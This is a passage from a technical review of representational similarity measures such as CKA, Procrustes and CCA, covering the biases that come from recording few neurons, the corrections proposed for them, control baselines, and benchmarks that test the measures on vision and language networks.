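Recording only some of a brain area's neurons biases CKA in the opposite direction, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. Removing the diagonal of the RSM does not correct this bias.

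The bias is easiest to see in the form of CKA that uses squared dot products between neurons. The numerator sums them over pairs of neurons from different systems, and the denominator uses the sums over pairs within each system. Suppose two laboratories each record 50 neurons from the same very large population, with so many stimuli that the previous bias disappears. All the neurons vary equally, and the population's responses vary equally in 100 dimensions. The squared correlation between two different neurons then averages 1/100, so the average in the numerator is 0.01. In the denominator, 50 of the 2,500 pairs within each system consist of a neuron and itself, with a correlation of 1, which raises the average to about 0.03. CKA is therefore 0.34, although it should be 1 because both samples come from the same population.

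In general, if the responses effectively vary in d₁ and d₂ dimensions, the expected score is roughly

true CKA / √((1 + (d₁ − 1)/p₁)(1 + (d₂ − 1)/p₂))

Murphy and colleagues could not have noticed this bias in their random data, because it multiplies the true score, which is 0 for unrelated responses.

Chun and colleagues reduce the bias by leaving out pairs that match a neuron with itself or a stimulus with itself. Some bias remains because CKA is a ratio, but much less than before. They tested the method on electrode recordings from two monkeys. When they split the electrodes in one brain area into two groups and compared them, the older estimators gave values well below 1 that depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes.

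After the correction, CKA between the two monkeys was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 in IT. Image classifiers' scores fell from V1 to IT by about the same factor, so relative to another monkey's brain, the classifiers did about equally well in all three areas. Their lower scores in IT therefore don't necessarily mean that they are poor models of it. The figures for agreement between brains are rough because they come from only two animals.

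Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, look at what happens to the individual patterns, or eigenvectors, that make up an RSM. When there are few neurons, each measured eigenvector is a mixture of the true one and others. The patterns with the most variance survive fairly well, while weak ones can disappear into the mixture. Kang and colleagues estimate the damage and reverse it in three steps:

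1. Estimate the population's true eigenvalues, assuming that they decline according to a power law.
2. From these, calculate how much each measured eigenvector should overlap with each true one.
3. Find the overlaps between the true eigenvectors and the other system's that best explain the measured overlaps.

The method can recover only the strongest patterns, but CKA depends mainly on those. In simulations with two identical populations, about 20 neurons were enough to infer a score close to 1. The researchers also applied the method to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from the visual area V2. The inferred similarity to every model was higher than the measured similarity, but there was no known true score to check it against, and the result depends on the power law.

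Recording too few neurons can also rank models in the wrong order. In another simulation, one model shared the brain's three strongest patterns and a second shared the next three. The second had the higher true score on SVCCA, which weights the patterns it keeps equally. With 30 neurons and 200 stimuli, the first model scored higher because the patterns it shared were easier to measure. CKA is less prone to this error. Under Chun and colleagues' formula, recording too few neurons shrinks every model's score by the same factor, so models whose neurons are all available should keep their order on average, though a single sample can still rank them wrongly.

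### Controls

Each of the usual baselines detects only some of these problems. Shuffling the stimuli in one system is a good check on the correction for too few stimuli. With 25,000 inputs, for example, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a corrected CKA of at most 0.00054 after shuffling. But shuffling removes a match based on a confound as thoroughly as a genuine one, so the pixel networks would easily pass this test. It also doesn't show how much a shortage of neurons has lowered the score.

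An untrained network with the same architecture is a stricter baseline. It shows how much of the match comes from the inputs and the architecture without learning, as in the comparison by Cui and colleagues. It can't reveal shortcuts that a network learns in training.

To detect such shortcuts, researchers need stimuli in which the rival features vary separately. In the example of glossy and round objects, they could use a light bulb, a dog, a tennis ball (round but matt) and a polished spoon (glossy but not round). The correlation between the two systems' RDMs then falls from 1 to −0.5, and uncorrected CKA falls from 1 to 0. Dujmović and colleagues recommend more RSA studies that manipulate images in this way to test a theory. They also recommend "controversial stimuli", images chosen because rival models make different predictions about them. Photographs have too many features for anyone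 to separate them all, so the researcher has to suspect a particular confound first.

Resampling shows how much a score depends on the particular stimuli and neurons in the study. Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling both at once to estimate the uncertainty of their distance between centred RSMs. They warn that this method is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero. A permutation test is one alternative in that case. Resampling cannot detect a confound that runs through the whole stimulus set, because every resample contains it. For that reason, Dujmović and colleagues also recommend repeating a comparison on several datasets whose stimuli were chosen in different ways.

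## Testing the measures on networks whose differences are known

Nobody knows how similar two brains or two trained networks are, so researchers usually have nothing to check a similarity score against. They can, however, create networks that differ in known ways and see which measures detect the differences. If measures with one kind of invariance consistently detected them best, that would be strong evidence about which transformations a comparison should ignore.

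*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to establish which networks a measure should score as more similar. In grounding by design, researchers train groups of networks differently and expect networks from the same group to score as more similar than networks from different groups. The layer-matching test that made CKA popular also used grounding by design. In grounding by prediction, researchers measure how much the networks' outputs differ and expect networks with more similar outputs to get higher similarity scores.

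### Changes that affect accuracy

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, want a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore others. They compared CKA, the Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA, mainly on BERT, an early Transformer language model.

The first check used copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. According to projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better, and the Procrustes distance did better than projection-weighted CCA but worse than CKA.

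The second check reversed the ranking. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, smallest first, until its distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from different seeds. Projection-weighted CCA passed that threshold after about 55 per cent of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on the layer had fallen from 80 to 75 per cent. The Procrustes distance passed it after about 85 per cent, with accuracy down to 70 per cent, and CKA after 97 per cent, with accuracy down to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

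They then turned these checks into a score. They took the most accurate network or layer in each set as the reference. For all the others, they correlated the distance from the reference with the gap in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman correlations for language models.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
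| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed for fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes rarely has the highest score but is always close to it, and its average of 0.58 is only slightly above CKA's 0.56 and projection-weighted CCA's 0.54. On image classifiers, Procrustes and CKA scored almost the same. All the measures did badly in the last two rows, and Procrustes and CKA also failed to predict which image classifiers would perform well on distorted pictures.

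Most of these tests measure what a new classifier can extract from a layer, which may differ from what the network itself uses. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* instead switches off groups of units and records how much the network's own performance drops. Procrustes and CKA again beat regularised versions of CCA on average, but by a smaller margin, and every measure tracked the network's performance less closely than it tracked what a linear classifier could extract.

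### Six tests on graphs, text and images

The ReSi benchmark is much broader. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. The networks include image classifiers, language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and graph networks, which classify items by their links to other items. Two of its six tests are grounded by prediction. They use ten networks that differ only in their seeds, and correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. The other four are grounded by design:

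- **Random labels.** Some networks learn from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones.
- **Shortcuts.** The training data contain an added hint that reveals the label always, sometimes or never.
- **Augmentation.** The groups differ in how heavily the researchers altered the training examples.
- **Layer order.** Within one network, layers that are close together should be more similar than layers that are far apart.

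The next table shows some results for BERT on film reviews and then for ResNet18 on photographs. In the first three columns, 1 means that every pair from the same group scored above every pair from different groups. The last column is a rank correlation with the distance between layers, signed so that higher is better. Jaccard similarity, a form of neighbour overlap, is the number of neighbours two networks share divided by the number found in either.

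| Measure | What it ignores | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft correlation match | Order and scale of neurons | 0.48, 0.72 | 0.34, 0.97 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.95, 0.11 |
| Procrustes | Rotations, overall scale | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.52, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, overall scale | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.87 |
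| Linear regression | Linear maps of the predictor | 0.40, 0.91 | 0.46, 0.99 | 0.40, 0.94 | 0.90, 0.55 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Most linear maps | 0.27, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.99 | 0.35, 0.90 | 1.00, 0.11 |
| Jaccard similarity | All but who the neighbours are | 0.35, 1.00 | 0.64, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.79 | 0.96, 0.55 |

No measure did best throughout. Over all tests, architectures and datasets, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, did best for images, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes was always in the top half.

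The tests may cause some of the inconsistency. Klabunde and colleagues checked that each group of networks behaved as intended, but they can't fully control what a network learns. Except in the layer test, the benchmark uses only the last hidden layer.

### Behaviour and family resemblance

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) used behaviour as the standard for judging similarity measures in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They trained linear readouts on 19 vision networks, some of them untrained, and compared the readouts' decisions on 20 datasets, including which images each got wrong and which classes it confused. They then checked whether pairs of networks that behaved alike also had similar representations.

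They also measured how well each score separated known groups, using d′. The d′ value is the average similarity within groups minus the average between groups, in units of the typical standard deviation. For trained against untrained networks, Procrustes had a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Soft matching was best at separating architectures, with a d′ of 1.61.

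In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) used architecture and training method to group 35 image networks into six families, such as convolutional networks trained with labels and Transformers trained without them. They then scored each measure by how well it separated the families.

| Measure | Correlation with behaviour (Bo and colleagues) | Separation of families, d′ (Wu and colleagues) |
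|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | – | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 2.96 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| RSA | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| CCA | 0.22 | 1.55 (projection-weighted) |

These results are the clearest evidence against loose measures. Bo and colleagues note that a trained network can predict an untrained one's activations well, so linear predictivity separates the two poorly. Their behavioural result is less informative about fine differences, because behaviour itself separated trained from untrained networks easily (d′ of at least 1.68) but hardly separated architectures (d′ of at most 0.61). A measure could therefore correlate well with behaviour largely by separating trained networks from untrained ones.

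Wu and colleagues found much the same ranking of measures when they used human visual areas instead of networks and tested how well each measure grouped the same area across people. They left out the CCA measures in this test because the areas had too many voxels for 1,000 images. They also combined all the measures into one similarity network, which raised d′ for the model families to 12.42. That figure is hard to compare with the others because the method repeatedly strengthens links between items with similar neighbours, which would tighten clusters in any case.

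### How much invariance explains

Performance varies fairly consistently with the transformations a measure ignores. Measures that ignore nearly all linear maps are usually the worst at telling groups of networks apart, though they do well when the relevant change affects directions with little variance, as in the deletion test. Measures that ignore only rotations and overall scale perform best overall. Soft matching, which matches individual neurons, is good at recognising architectures but did poorly on layer order in ResNet18. Neighbour-based measures range from the top of the table to near the bottom, depending on the data.

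But measures with the same invariances can differ as much as measures with different ones. CKA and Procrustes both ignore rotations and scale, yet on layer order in ResNet18, CKA scored 0.87 and Procrustes 0.55. In the family test, CKA scored 0.95 higher than Procrustes, while soft matching, which has different invariances, scored 0.63 higher than Procrustes.

Ding and colleagues trace the difference between CKA and Procrustes to how they weight directions. If two centred layers vary along the same directions, with singular values σᵢ and τᵢ, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of (σᵢ − τᵢ)², so every direction contributes its own difference. CKA depends on the products σᵢ²τᵢ², which the largest values dominate. For example, if a layer has one singular value of 4 and four of 1, the four small directions hold a fifth of the variance. Deleting them lowers the normalised Procrustes similarity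 to 0.89 but CKA only to 0.99. CCA ignores the singular values, which may be why it was so sensitive to the random seed.

A newer family of measures varies the weighting and nothing else. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, turn the centred RSM K into a table of probabilities for a random walk from one stimulus to another:

P = J/n + αK

where J is a matrix of ones and α is small enough to keep every entry from being negative. The probabilities for t steps are in Pᵗ. The rows and columns of K add up to zero, so all products of J and K vanish, and Pᵗ = J/n + αᵗKᵗ. Centring removes J/n, and the cosine similarity cancels αᵗ. With linear CKA, the new score is therefore ordinary CKA with every eigenvalue raised to the power t. Eigenvalues of 9 and 1 become 81 and 1 after two steps. At t = 0 all the non-zero eigenvalues would equal 1, which is CCA. Every whole-number t from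 1 upwards has exactly the invariances of CKA.

Khandaita and Gerken report that their measures set new records on ReSi's accuracy and output tests for both language and vision. Some versions of the measures also combine several layers of each network, so the weighting may not be the only reason for these results.

Overall scale matters as well. On BERT with random labels, Procrustes scored 0.49 when both response matrices were first scaled to the same size, and 0.86 when they were not. These two versions differ in whether they are invariant to scale, which has not been the concern of the dispute about rotations and linear maps. Another ReSi measure scored 0.99. It finds the same best rotation as Procrustes but then averages the cosines between matching responses.

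Neighbour-based measures can't be ranked against the others in general, because neighbours and overall layout can vary independently. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, show this with 20 artificial points in five classes. When they rearranged the classes but kept each class's internal layout, ordinary RSA was 0.14 and a version restricted to the three nearest neighbours was 1. When they kept the classes in place and shuffled the points inside them, ordinary RSA was 0.93 and a version restricted to the single nearest neighbour was −0.16.

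The restricted version is still a correlation between distances, so local and global scores are on the same scale. Across 16 language models, agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts but only about 0.10 when each text's neighbourhood was 0.5 per cent of the set. Some drop is expected because nearby pairs span a narrow range of distances, so small errors can change their order. Still, a researcher who used only the global score would miss most of the disagreement about closely related texts.

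### Who decides the right answer?

Each of these tests assumes a purpose for measuring similarity, and which measure does best can depend on that purpose. In their first check, for example, Ding and colleagues faulted projection-weighted CCA for reacting strongly to the random seed. But the same measure came first in their test on misleading sentence pairs, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent depending only on the fine-tuning seed.

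Family resemblance is no safer as a standard. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) concede in *Measuring the Measures*, which presents an earlier version of the family test, that its right answers come from human intuition and that networks from different families may really converge. Their later results suggest that some networks do. In the combined similarity network, all the networks trained without labels formed one cluster, whether convolutional or Transformer, although the scoring had treated them as two families. A measure that showed this similarity more strongly would have scored lower.

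The tests are still useful despite this objection. Kornblith and colleagues called measuring similarity an "ill-defined problem" because it is unclear which aspects of a representation should count. Stating a purpose settles which aspects count, so a measure can then fail. For example, CKA's 0.46 against 0.57 is a good reason to avoid it when predicting where fine-tuned language models will break. There is also good reason to avoid projection-weighted CCA when checking whether networks learned from the same labels.

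The purpose of a comparison can even determine the measure in advance. Harvey and colleagues, for example, derived CKA from the agreement between linear readouts. Bo and colleagues defined behaviour by linear readouts from the same layer, so CKA's good result in their test is partly expected from the mathematics. That result is weaker evidence of how well CKA would work for systems that read their representations in another way. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a readout relying on a few neurons could favour measures that keep the native axes.

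Function is also a flawed standard because networks with the same function can have different RSMs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that pairs of networks with very similar representations almost always performed about equally well, but so did many pairs with dissimilar representations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) likewise found that stitched networks could work well at quite different values of CKA. A low score for two networks that behave alike may therefore be correct, even though it counts as an error when measures are judged by their rank correlation with behaviour. A fairer test would penalise only high scores for networks that behave differently.

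The choice of stimuli also affects what a measure detects. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that when the images span many categories, CKA mostly reflects both networks' ability to sort them. It found the highest CKA among the networks with the least capacity, and restricting the images to dog breeds exposed disagreements that the broader set had hidden. A benchmark that uses only broad categories may therefore favor measures that detect competence at the task.

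Some comparisons need information that none of these measures uses. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) compared recurrent networks, whose activity keeps changing over time, after full, partial or no pretraining. CKA and Procrustes did not distinguish the three groups. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares the rules by which activity moves from one state to the next, gave a distance of 0.34 between the fully and partly pretrained networks, and 0.60 between the fully pretrained networks and those with no pretraining.
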